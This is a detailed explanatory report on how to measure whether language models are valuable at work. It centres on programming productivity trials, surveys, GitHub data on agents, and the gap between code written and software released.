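# Where language models are clearly valuable at work: coding compared with law, medicine, administration and other professional uses

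## What it means for a language model to be valuable at work

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text or computer code in reply to instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Programmers use them to write software, lawyers to draft contracts, doctors to write up consultations, and civil servants to summarise documents. Researchers have tested them at work more often in programming than in any other occupation, and many people conclude, perhaps rightly, that programming is where they are clearly valuable. However, "valuable" can mean that a model scores well on a test, saves time, helps people deliver more products or brings a financial gain, and people often treat evidence of one of these as proof of another.

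### Models, chatbots and agents

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a stretch of text. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. The process repeats over billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and code, answers that turn out to be correct. Neither stage guarantees truth, so a model can produce a fluent but false sentence, which researchers call a hallucination.

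Workers use language models through products built around them. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other components. These products usually take one of three forms.

Autocomplete proposes the next few words or lines while the worker types. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) dates its wide adoption among programmers to GitHub Copilot, which appeared in June 2022. A chatbot answers questions, and the worker typically copies the useful part of the answer into a document or program. An agent is a language model set up to carry out many steps by itself, using tools such as files, programs and the web. A coding agent can open a project, edit several files, run the program, read the error messages and try again. Some agents work while the programmer watches and approves each change, and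 others work alone on an assignment and return a finished proposal. The same product can now often do both.

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) distinguishes agents from autocomplete and chatbots by who carries out the work, not by the quality of the model. With autocomplete or a chatbot, the human reads the suggestion, adapts it, puts it in place and runs it. An agent does all of this itself, while the human specifies the job beforehand and verifies it afterwards. The distinction also applies to other occupations. Asked about a lease, a chatbot returns a paragraph on break clauses. An agent can go through a folder of two hundred leases, extract every break clause and save them in a table, and somebody then has to decide how far to trust the table. So a measurement of autocomplete is weak evidence about agents, even in the same occupation.

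### Jobs and tasks

Economists treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, an approach that David Autor and colleagues popularised in 2003. A new technology changes the cost or speed of particular tasks, and its effect on the job is the sum of those changes. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of work, splits 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks. A language model can help with some of the tasks listed for massage therapists, such as drawing up treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients elsewhere, but it cannot give a massage.

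Speeding up a task matters more to a job when the task fills more of the week. If a solicitor spends a fifth of a 40-hour week drafting and a model halves the drafting time, the solicitor gets back four hours. If the task fills 2% of the week, the same halving gives back 24 minutes. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating time spent on work tasks* that counting entries on a task list hides this difference. Barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilising instruments as highly important, but surely spend far more of the day cutting hair. AI could therefore do half the tasks in a job and still barely change the job, if those tasks take up little of the week.

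*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) sets out the standard economic model, in which a firm compares the cost of having a person or a machine do each task and chooses the cheaper option. The cost of using a language model has to include the cost of having a person check the result.

### Four claims

The statement that a language model is valuable for some piece of work can mean any of the following:

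- *Capability*: the model can do the task in a test.
- *Task gain*: a worker does the task faster or better with the model than without it.
- *Output gain*: more finished products or services reach the people they are for.
- *Return*: a firm or an economy has more money after paying for the AI, the checking and the errors.

Suppose an analyst at a parcel company spends four hours every Friday on a report about late deliveries. In a test with tidy sample data, a language model writes a report that graders score as highly as the analyst's, so the model has the capability. But at the company, two depots swapped codes in March and nobody noted it in the spreadsheet. Fixing the model's draft takes up all the time it saved, so there is no task gain.

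Suppose the company cleans up the spreadsheet. The report now takes two hours and is as accurate as before, which is a large task gain. But the company still wants only one report a week, and the two spare hours go on email, so output is unchanged.

Then a director asks for a second report, on damaged parcels. The analyst delivers both in the four hours that one used to take, so output has doubled. But none of the thirty managers on the mailing list opens either report, so no van takes a different route and the company has lost the price of the AI subscription. It could lose more if a manager acted on a wrong figure that the analyst had missed. This would be an *undetected error*, a mistake that passes the check and reaches someone who relies on it.

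Some of these claims can be true without the others. The company could have still produced a single report but paid for two fewer hours of work, earning a return without increasing output. Or the analyst could have gone home early on Fridays, a real benefit that would not appear in the company's accounts.

### Counting finished work

Output is easiest to count where work leaves a trail, and programming leaves an unusually good one. Programmers keep a project's files, with the history of every change, in a repository, often on the platform GitHub. Four terms from GitHub's glossary recur in nearly every study of AI and programming:

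- A *commit* is a saved change to one or more files, with a record of who made it.
- A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program, which other programmers review and then accept or refuse.
- A *merge* takes the changes from one version of the files and applies them to another, usually the main one.
- A *release* is a version of the program that its makers package and publish for others to use.

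A rise in commits is evidence that programmers are getting through more of the early work, while a rise in releases is evidence that their output has increased, though some releases may go unused.

Even with good counts, time saved is a poor measure of value, because people change what they do once a task takes less time. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of an imaginary engineer who completes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

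This engineer's productivity gain depends on which day's work is measured. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The value of the day's work has risen by an amount between the two, about 41% if value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, METR's example formula. The gap between these measures widens as AI gets faster. If AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the gains are 67% on the old work, 200% on the new work and 124% in value.

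This ordering assumes that people divide their time sensibly and judge correctly where AI helps them, which METR admits may not hold. Still, it explains why people often exaggerate how much AI helps them. A worker asked "how long would this week's work have taken you without AI?" gives the new-work figure, which may include tasks nobody would have bothered with before. METR calls a job that someone does only because AI has made it quick, such as the second parcel report, a "Cadillac task".

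### What evidence each claim needs

A claim that a language model can do a piece of work needs support from a test that resembles that work. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what its makers intend. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to tests of language models, and relevance to real settings is part of the problem it describes. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) points out that test designers build their tests to be portable between organisations, while a firm's decision depends on the things that differ between organisations. For example, whether a credit analyst can rely on a model's repayment analysis depends on that bank's documents, its credit policy and how much time its reviewers have.

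The other claims all need a comparison with work done without AI. An office that buys an AI tool and then gets faster might have got faster anyway, because of a quiet quarter or a better manager.

The most reliable comparison is a *randomised trial*, an experiment that randomly assigns the AI to some people or tasks and not others. With enough people, the groups will be similar on average in skill, workload and enthusiasm, so a difference in results can be attributed to the tool. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) notes that such trials are easier for software than for something like a new road, because an employer can switch access on or off for each person. Where refusing access is awkward, the trial can randomise who gets it first, or who gets training and encouragement to use it.

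The same guidance describes an invented trial in which a department picks civil servants who write briefing notes for ministers and gives a random half of them a language model. Everyone logs their notes and hours. An expert who does not know which notes involved the model scores a sample for accuracy and quality, and evaluators check the final notes for hallucinations. In the invented results, a note takes 3 hours 15 minutes with the model and 4 hours 55 minutes without, a task gain of about a third at nearly equal quality. But both groups finish about five notes each over the period, so these figures show no output gain, and the trial does not show whether the department saved money.

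Often it is too late to randomise who gets a tool, because everyone who wanted it already has it. Researchers then compare the change among adopters with the change among similar non-adopters, a method economists call *difference-in-differences*. Suppose law firms with a new AI tool go from closing 40 files a month to closing 50, while similar firms without it go from 40 to 46. The adopters closed ten more files a month, but they would probably have closed six of those without the tool, so its estimated effect is four files a month.

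The comparison depends on how similar the two groups are. *Quality in policy impact evaluation*, another piece of UK government guidance, treats the method as strong when the groups have moved in parallel in the past and as risky when this hasn't been shown. AI makes matching harder for two reasons. First, people choose when to adopt it. A programmer may install an agent because a big project is starting, and Quispe and Xu concede that none of their checks can fully separate the agent's effect from the project's. Second, non-adopters are hard to find, since many people use AI without any record of it. Demirer and colleagues get round the second problem by matching each adopter with an equally active programmer from the same calendar week one year earlier.

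Timing one task can establish only a task gain. Showing an output gain requires counting finished work over weeks or months. Showing a return requires accounts that include the subscription, the hours of checking and the cost of mistakes, and a comparison with what the firm would have earned without the AI. Each kind of evidence is slower and more expensive to collect than the one before, which is one reason there is much more evidence about tasks than about financial returns.

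### When a use is clearly valuable

In this report, a use of a language model is *clearly valuable* if researchers have measured its gains against a comparison, the gains recur across settings, and they outweigh the effort of checking and the harm from errors.

Recurrence matters because a pilot usually involves one employer, one tool and a group of willing volunteers. The UK guidance on AI says that a pilot's findings may not hold at larger scale, in another context or at a later date. Over time, a gain from a language model may fade as the novelty wears off, and a disappointing result may no longer apply because nobody uses the model that was tested.

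A numerical example illustrates the third condition. Suppose a model saves an hour on each draft, and the *checking cost*, the time and skill needed to find out whether the draft is right, is 25 minutes, leaving a saving of 35 minutes. If one draft in fifty contains an undetected error that takes 20 hours to fix, errors add an average of 24 minutes per draft, and the net saving falls to 11 minutes. If the error takes 40 hours to fix, the firm loses an average of 13 minutes per draft, even though each worker can truthfully report being 35 minutes faster. The frequency and consequences of such errors also affect any estimate of how large a risk the use carries and how precisely that risk can be described.

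A use can meet this standard for a single task even if no firm has recorded a profit from it, but the evidence then covers only that task. A use that doesn't meet the standard may still be valuable, since often it falls short only because nobody has run the comparison.

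## How much faster programmers work with language models

The most direct way to test whether AI speeds up programming is to give many programmers the same task, let a random selection of them use AI, and time everyone. Peng and colleagues published a trial like this in 2023, in which participants had to write a very basic HTTP server (a program that sends web pages to a browser) in JavaScript. According to the summary in *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster than those without, and less experienced programmers gained more.

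Here "55.8% faster" means 55.8% less time. An exercise that takes 100 minutes without Copilot takes about 44 with it, so a programmer could do about 2.3 such exercises in 100 minutes. Some later accounts, including *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), describe the result as a 55.8% increase in productivity, but the increase in output is more than double that. Researchers in this field report time savings, output increases and multiples such as "2x", which are easy to confuse.

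Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, give reasons to doubt that ordinary work would speed up as much. A basic HTTP server is unlike most of what programmers write for a living. Participants could see the automatic tests their code had to pass, and Copilot's training data probably contained many similar servers. Other trials with set exercises also recorded gains, though some were smaller. Paradis and colleagues, for example, measured a 21% saving in time.

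Cui and colleagues studied 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs in field experiments at three companies. Those with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks. In another paper, Cui and colleagues report that access to Copilot raised pull requests per week by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

These were randomised trials of real work, so they are much better evidence about jobs than the server exercise. Their weakness is that they counted pull requests, and Becker and colleagues point out that AI can raise that number without anyone doing more work. For example, a programmer who used to propose a new login page as one change might now propose the form, the button and the error messages separately, which triples the count for the same page.

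Quispe and Xu note that Cui and colleagues also found larger gains for developers who were newer to their jobs, and that all these early trials tested autocomplete or chatbots, not agents. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and found that junior developers generally seem to benefit more. Results for senior developers were mixed. Some papers report smaller gains, some report no significant effect, one reports a decline, and one reports gains only for experienced developers. Benefits tended to be smaller on harder tasks.

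### Experts on their own projects

The early trials had the least coverage of very experienced programmers working on large projects they know well. Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial with 16 such programmers between February and June 2025. The participants maintained well-known open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average and had each made about 1,500 commits. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes.

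Each developer listed jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on each job. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens, submitted each change for the project's usual review, made any corrections the reviewer asked for, and noted how long they had spent before and after review. METR paid them $150 an hour.

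The developers completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. Jobs took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

This design avoids the login-page problem, because the developers defined every job before the coin toss. The recorded times also include much of the checking, since they cover reading the AI's code and responding to reviewers. The developers timed themselves, but the error from a consistent habit such as rounding down would mostly cancel out, because it would affect jobs both with and without AI. If AI makes time seem to pass more quickly, the developers would have reported too little time on the AI jobs, and the true slowdown would be larger than the measured one.

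The developers did not notice the slowdown. They predicted before starting that AI would cut their time by 24%, and estimated afterward that it had cut it by 20%. Becker and colleagues also described the study in detail to economists and machine-learning experts and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The economists predicted a time saving of 39% and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

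The trial had only sixteen developers, and METR later gave the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown as 2% to 39%. The lower end is close to no effect. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although 93% had used language models. Becker and colleagues examined 20 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown, and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other nine. Many of the five were particular to this setting, and the researchers say their results do not show that AI is useless to programmers elsewhere.

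*Modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalyses the trial. If the effect of AI varies between groups of programmers as much as effects vary in medical and economic trials, a repeat of the study could find that tasks take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI. The reanalysis still puts the probability of an average slowdown at 66–79%. So the trial is decent evidence that AI slowed down programmers like its participants in early 2025, but weak evidence about programmers in general. Its more lasting finding is probably that sixteen experts could be wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, even after dozens of hours of direct experience.

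### The repeat trial and the developers who would not give up AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, from a wider range of projects, some small or recent. METR (2026) reported the results in February 2026, with data on more than 800 tasks.

The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have made no difference. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster doesn't establish a year's progress, because the intervals for those two estimates overlap and the ten developers who returned were the ones still willing to do half their work without AI.

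METR's main problem was finding developers who were willing to work without AI half the time. During 2025, agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex became popular with open-source developers, and more of them told METR that they did not want to do this. Those who expected the most from AI therefore tended to stay out of the trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to persuade them to join.

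Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had left out certain jobs because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much the old-fashioned way, which they compared to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

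A trial can miss much of the time AI saves if developers keep some jobs out of it. Suppose a developer has ten jobs. Nine take two hours each without AI and 5% less with it. The tenth takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI would halve the total, from 38 hours to about 19. But if the developer keeps the tenth job out of the trial, the researchers will measure only the 5% saving.

Other problems also affected the results. Some developers were less likely to finish a job if the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those jobs. If people give up on the jobs that turn out to be hard, the jobs they finish will make working without AI look faster than it is. Some developers produced different work with AI, for instance with more tests or documentation. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running struggled to say how much of their own time the agent's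 job had taken.

METR concluded that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding developers up, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. It thinks the estimates are likely too low. TFD (2026) tried to work out how much too low in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, and found a 6% speed-up across all developers. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who seemed to benefit most had a 25% speed-up.

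TFD, a pseudonymous blogger, then supposed that half the relevant developers and jobs were missing and that the missing ones resembled the high end of those observed. The overall speed-up would then be about 20%. TFD deliberately chose values that lean towards large speed-ups, and says the result is not a best guess. Still, it suggests that the true gain could be several times larger only if the missing jobs were quite unlike the ones in the data. They may well be, because nobody submitted the kind of job that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI.

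### Speed and value in METR's survey

With its trial having problems, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast.

METR also asked about the value of the work, because "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick, inflate the figure for speed. The survey asked about value in three ways. One version asked how many months respondents would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, the team would have to hire to replace them. A third asked what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI as without, well below the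 figure for speed.

Even the answers to the questions about months and fractions differed noticeably, although METR had designed the two questions to give equivalent results. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match one month's work should also have said that half the value would have remained. The respondents also thought that AI was helping them more over time. They estimated that it had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and would multiply it by 2.5 in March 2027.

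The numbers may be unreliable for several reasons. METR recruited largely through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be heavily over-represented. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the 2025 trial and may have lowered their estimates because of it, perhaps too much, or they may do different work.

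METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public results of two respondents' work, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It thought another respondent's agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work, but suspected that the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value.

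### Comparing one model with another

If programmers will not work without AI, researchers can let everyone use it and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot of this approach. Each participant had eight working hours to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 (from February 2026) or Fable 5 (from June).

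People with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study counted only active human time, so it didn't have to decide how to treat the minutes when an agent works and its user does something else. Every participant had the same task, so nobody could hold back the jobs best suited to AI. Both groups had a strong model, so nobody faced eight hours of manual work.

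This design no longer measures the benefit of AI over no AI. It also covers only one task, which is unusually well suited to comparing models. The running time of a script gives an exact score after every attempt, and the script can nearly always be made faster, so a better model has room to show its advantage. Much programming doesn't leave that room, since once a bug is fixed, a stronger model cannot fix it any further. METR chose a task from AI research because programmers' speed affects how quickly AI companies can improve their own models, the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

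### An average across studies

Results range from 56% less time to 19% more. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) estimated an average effect by combining 14 studies of programmers' productivity that appeared between 2022 and 2025. Nine measured the time to complete a task, four counted commits and one counted lines of code. The researchers used a statistic called Hedges' g to put these measures on one scale.

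Hedges' g is the difference between the average results of two groups, divided by the typical spread of results within the groups:

g = J × (average with AI − average without AI) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals' results vary around their group's average. J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. When the measure is time, researchers flip the sign so that a positive g always means AI helped.

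Suppose programmers take an hour on average to do a task without AI, and the standard deviation is 30 minutes. If AI saves them ten minutes, g is 10 divided by 30, or about 0.33. Maier and colleagues found an overall average g of 0.33, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If results follow a bell curve, a g of 0.33 means the average programmer with AI does better than about 63% of programmers without it.

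The average conceals large differences between settings:

| Setting | Studies | g | Share of programmers without AI whom the average programmer with AI outperforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 | 77% |
| Company | 3 | 0.19 | 58% |
| Open source | 4 | 0.01 | 50% |

Only the laboratory result differs significantly from zero. Maier and colleagues infer that the gains shrink considerably in realistic conditions, where programmers deal with old code, colleagues and quality standards. The setting accounted for about 36% of the variation between studies, and most of the rest remained unexplained.

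Some of the contrast may come from how g is calculated. Times vary relatively little in a laboratory, where everyone does the same exercise, but real jobs range from ten minutes to several days. If AI saves 20 minutes on a job that averages an hour, g is 0.8 when the standard deviation is 25 minutes and only 0.2 when it is 100 minutes. So a drop from 0.73 to 0.19 does not mean that three quarters of the time saved has disappeared. Studies that adjust for the difficulty of each job reduce this problem, but g is still a poor guide to how many hours anyone will save.

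The company figure also rests on just three studies, too few to distinguish a modest gain from none. More worryingly, the studies with a lower risk of bias, meaning fewer design flaws that could distort the result, averaged a g of 0.08, while the others averaged 0.50. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives some reason to doubt the larger estimates.

Maier and colleagues also added the studies one at a time in order of publication and found that the average hardly changed as models improved. They suggest that model power may not be the main factor in how much programmers gain. That was a reasonable reading of studies up to 2025, most of which tested autocomplete and chatbots, but we can infer little from it about the agents that programmers adopted afterwards.

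### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

Some of the best evidence on those agents comes from Microsoft, where engineers could use two of them, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, in early 2026. Both run from the command line, a text window where programmers type instructions. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January 5 to April 29 and counted their merged pull requests.

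Microsoft had not randomised who used the agents, so the researchers had to estimate what the users would have done without them. They took engineers who had used an agent in the week of January 5, and divided engineers who never used either agent into ten groups. They fitted a statistical model to the previous 461 days of data to capture how the adopters' daily number of merged pull requests had moved in relation to those ten groups. They then used the model to project how many pull requests the adopters would have merged from January onwards without the agents. The projection accounts for holidays, company deadlines and general growth because these affect everyone.

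The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than projected, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, and found a difference of −1.1%, close to the expected zero. The gain also lasted, at 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop small enough to be due to chance. By contrast, an earlier study by He and colleagues found that open-source projects adopting Cursor had a burst of extra activity that disappeared by the third month.

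The Microsoft engineers already had other versions of Copilot, including autocomplete, a chatbot and an agent inside their code editors. So the 24% is an estimate of what command-line agents added to those tools, and the total effect of AI on these engineers could be larger. But the engineers studied were active programmers who had tried the agents in the first week, so they were probably keener than average and perhaps better placed to benefit. If many of them happened to start busy projects that January, the 24% would also include the effect of those projects.

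Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore also compared each engineer's own weeks. In weeks when engineers used an agent on three days, they merged 15% more pull requests than in weeks when they did not use one, and with five or more days of use they merged 50% more. This comparison controls for permanent differences between engineers, but not for differences between weeks. For example, an engineer who spends a week in meetings uses no agent and merges nothing, which would link agent use to output even if the agent had no effect. The researchers accept that heavier use may coincide with easier work, and treat this result as an association.

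Merged pull requests also measure output, and are an imperfect measure of speed. Some engineers said that agents let them attempt changes they would never have made otherwise, such as splitting a huge test project into separate files. This extra work may be useful, but it does not show that the old work takes less time. The researchers add that counting merged pull requests rewards small, frequent changes and may miss costs such as more complicated code. They also disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub. An increase in merged pull requests does not by itself show that more software is released.

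The amount of code programmers produce can differ even more from how much faster they work. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies a gain of more than two times for an individual researcher. That would be a very large gain, but two is much less than eight, and the estimate depends on the assumptions as well as the amount of code.

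### When Fable 5 disappeared for 19 days

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a US export control directive forced the company to suspend the model for all customers. Access returned on July 1. For those 19 days, Fable 5 users had to use weaker models, mostly Opus 4.8, whatever they were working on. That makes the suspension a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that changes people's access to something almost at random.

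In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) tested whether a better model helps people finish more work. Claude Code can add a line to a programmer's work that names the model involved, and Hua used these lines to identify 297 developers on GitHub who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of problems taken from real software projects, and Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2%.

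During the suspension, Fable 5's share of the first group's pull requests fell from 82% to under 1%, then recovered to 27% when access returned. Hua found that the proportion of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, but the interval ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so there was no detectable difference.

However, this measure had little room to improve. Before Fable 5 came out, the developers who went on to use it were already merging 92.7% of their pull requests within a week, so the rate could have risen by only about seven points. A merge rate also doesn't measure speed. If a programmer goes from two pull requests a day to four and merges all of them, output doubles but the merge rate stays at 100%.

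A merge also did not usually mean that anyone else had approved the work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, Hua found that developers had merged their own work 95% of the time, and that 90% of the requests had no approval from another account. The median time from proposing a change to merging it was under half an hour. Such a merge mainly shows that the developer was satisfied, so a stronger model could have produced better code without changing the merge rate.

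Hua recognised the ceiling and looked at measures that had more room to change. About three quarters of pull requests were merging within an hour, and that share did not change either. The most informative check covers six other occasions in 2026 when Anthropic released a new model. Developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests in the following week, relative to those who did not switch, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. A jump as large as 30% is therefore unlikely, but a gain of several percent is possible and would be worthwhile from a single upgrade. The comparison also covers only one week on either side of each release, so developers had little time to learn what the new model could do.

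Two differences may explain why METR's pilot found a larger effect, with Fable 5 nearly halving the time needed. METR compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, an older model than the Opus 4.8 that most of Hua's developers fell back on, and it chose a demanding task. Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents jobs that the older model could already do. If so, a better model will help a lot on hard problems but make little difference to an ordinary week's work, at least until developers start giving it harder jobs. Hua found no sign that they had done so. After the upgrades, the proposals did not get longer, mention more files or contain a larger share of new features.

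Hua's results concern switching from one strong model to a stronger one, so they are not evidence that programmers would have been just as productive without a model.

### What is established, and why asking programmers cannot settle the rest

AI clearly speeds up small, self-contained programming exercises, since even early autocomplete did so in randomised trials. There is also good evidence that programmers in companies get more changes merged with AI. The increases at Microsoft and Accenture and across Cui and colleagues' three experiments are mostly between 8% and 26%, and they come from both randomised and non-randomised comparisons. It is unclear how much of this is time saved and how much is smaller or less important changes.

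In early 2025, AI slowed down experts working on large projects that they knew well. It probably speeds them up now, but no one has a reliable estimate of how much. None of these trials compares working with the agents of late 2026 to working without AI, and METR's experience suggests that recruiting for such a trial would be difficult.

Most programmers are enthusiastic about language models when asked, but Wittig and colleagues found that the measured effect on productivity depends on how researchers measure it. In the papers they reviewed that dealt directly with productivity, 71% of results based on people's perceptions were positive and 7% were negative, compared with 55% and 14% of results based on objective measures. These figures are a rough guide because they pool several results from the same papers and count only their direction, so they can't show how much people's perceptions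 exaggerate the gains.

Survey wording contributes to the problem. Many surveys ask people whether they agree with a statement such as "My productivity is improved using the AI tool". People can only disagree, whether the tool slows them down or makes no difference, so their answers can't show that it slowed anyone down.

A programmer who has just fixed a bug with an agent can only guess how long it would have taken by hand. Reading an agent's code while it works may also feel less tiring than writing the code, and it is easy to mistake less effort for less time. This could explain why the developers in the 2025 trial still believed that AI had helped them. In the later trial, some developers turned down paid work rather than do it by hand. That is stronger evidence than a survey answer, but it shows that they prefer working with AI, which may be partly a matter of comfort rather than speed.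 Comfort may also partly explain why the median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month.

Programmers don't all exaggerate their speedup by the same amount, so researchers can't correct their reports by subtracting a constant. METR knows of only one study that has compared felt and measured gains in the same people, the 2025 trial, in which 16 developers were too optimistic by about 40 percentage points. They used tools that most programmers have since replaced, on projects unlike those most programmers work on. Someone who now reports working three times as fast may be exaggerating by more than they were, by less, or hardly at all.

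## From code written to software shipped and used

Writing code faster is a task gain, and it becomes an output gain only if more finished software reaches users. Before that happens, someone has to fit the new code into the rest of the program, review it, fix any problems and decide when to release it. GitHub data include counts for each stage, so researchers can track a gain from writing the code to releasing the software.

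Demirer and colleagues combined the public records of more than 100,000 programmers with Microsoft's confidential data on who used Copilot. They compared autocomplete, supervised agents that work while the programmer watches, and autonomous agents that work alone.

Because programmers often pick up a new tool just as they get busy, the researchers paired each adopter with a programmer from a year earlier who had opened a pull request on the matching day and had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks. Their main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed.

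As a check, they applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits, either because Docker is useful or because some of them were still in a busy period. Even if that whole increase were bias, a bias of that size would explain only a small part of the 109% increase from supervised agents.

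### How the gain shrinks before release

The increases were largest for lines of code and smallest for releases:

| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
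| Releases | 10% | 20% | no separate estimate | 30% |

The last column adds up the other three, because programmers tend to keep their old tools when they adopt new ones. Autonomous agents have no separate estimate for releases because they cannot publish a release themselves.

*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) contrasts an eightfold increase in lines of code with a 30% increase in releases, but the two figures cover different sets of tools. Supervised agents alone produced the eightfold increase in code, and they raised releases by 20%. All three tools together raised releases by 30% and multiplied lines of code by about 17.

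Lines of code are a poor measure of work because agents tend to write long-winded code, but that can't explain the whole decline. Gains also shrank for autocomplete users, who accept or reject each suggestion themselves, and between commits and releases, where the length of the code doesn't matter.

The figures are averages of each programmer's percentage change, so they give people who do very little the same weight as people who do a lot. If one programmer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of programmers and by 62% among the most active. Total work has therefore probably grown less than the table suggests.

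The release figures also cover a smaller group, because the researchers could calculate a percentage change only for people who had published a release before adopting the tool. Only 2,800 of the about 17,300 people who adopted Claude Code had. They published 29% more releases, while the estimates for Copilot's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. Demirer and colleagues report that the gains shrink in the same way at every level of prior activity, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be the main cause of the shrinkage.

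A more serious problem is that releases vary in size. A team that publishes an update every month could double the number of new features in each one without changing its release count. The 20% and 30% figures could therefore understate how much more software people are finishing.

### More apps, but no more use

App stores offer another measure of output, because they record both when an app appears and how much people use it. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. New apps on Google Play fell for years, to 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no such increase.

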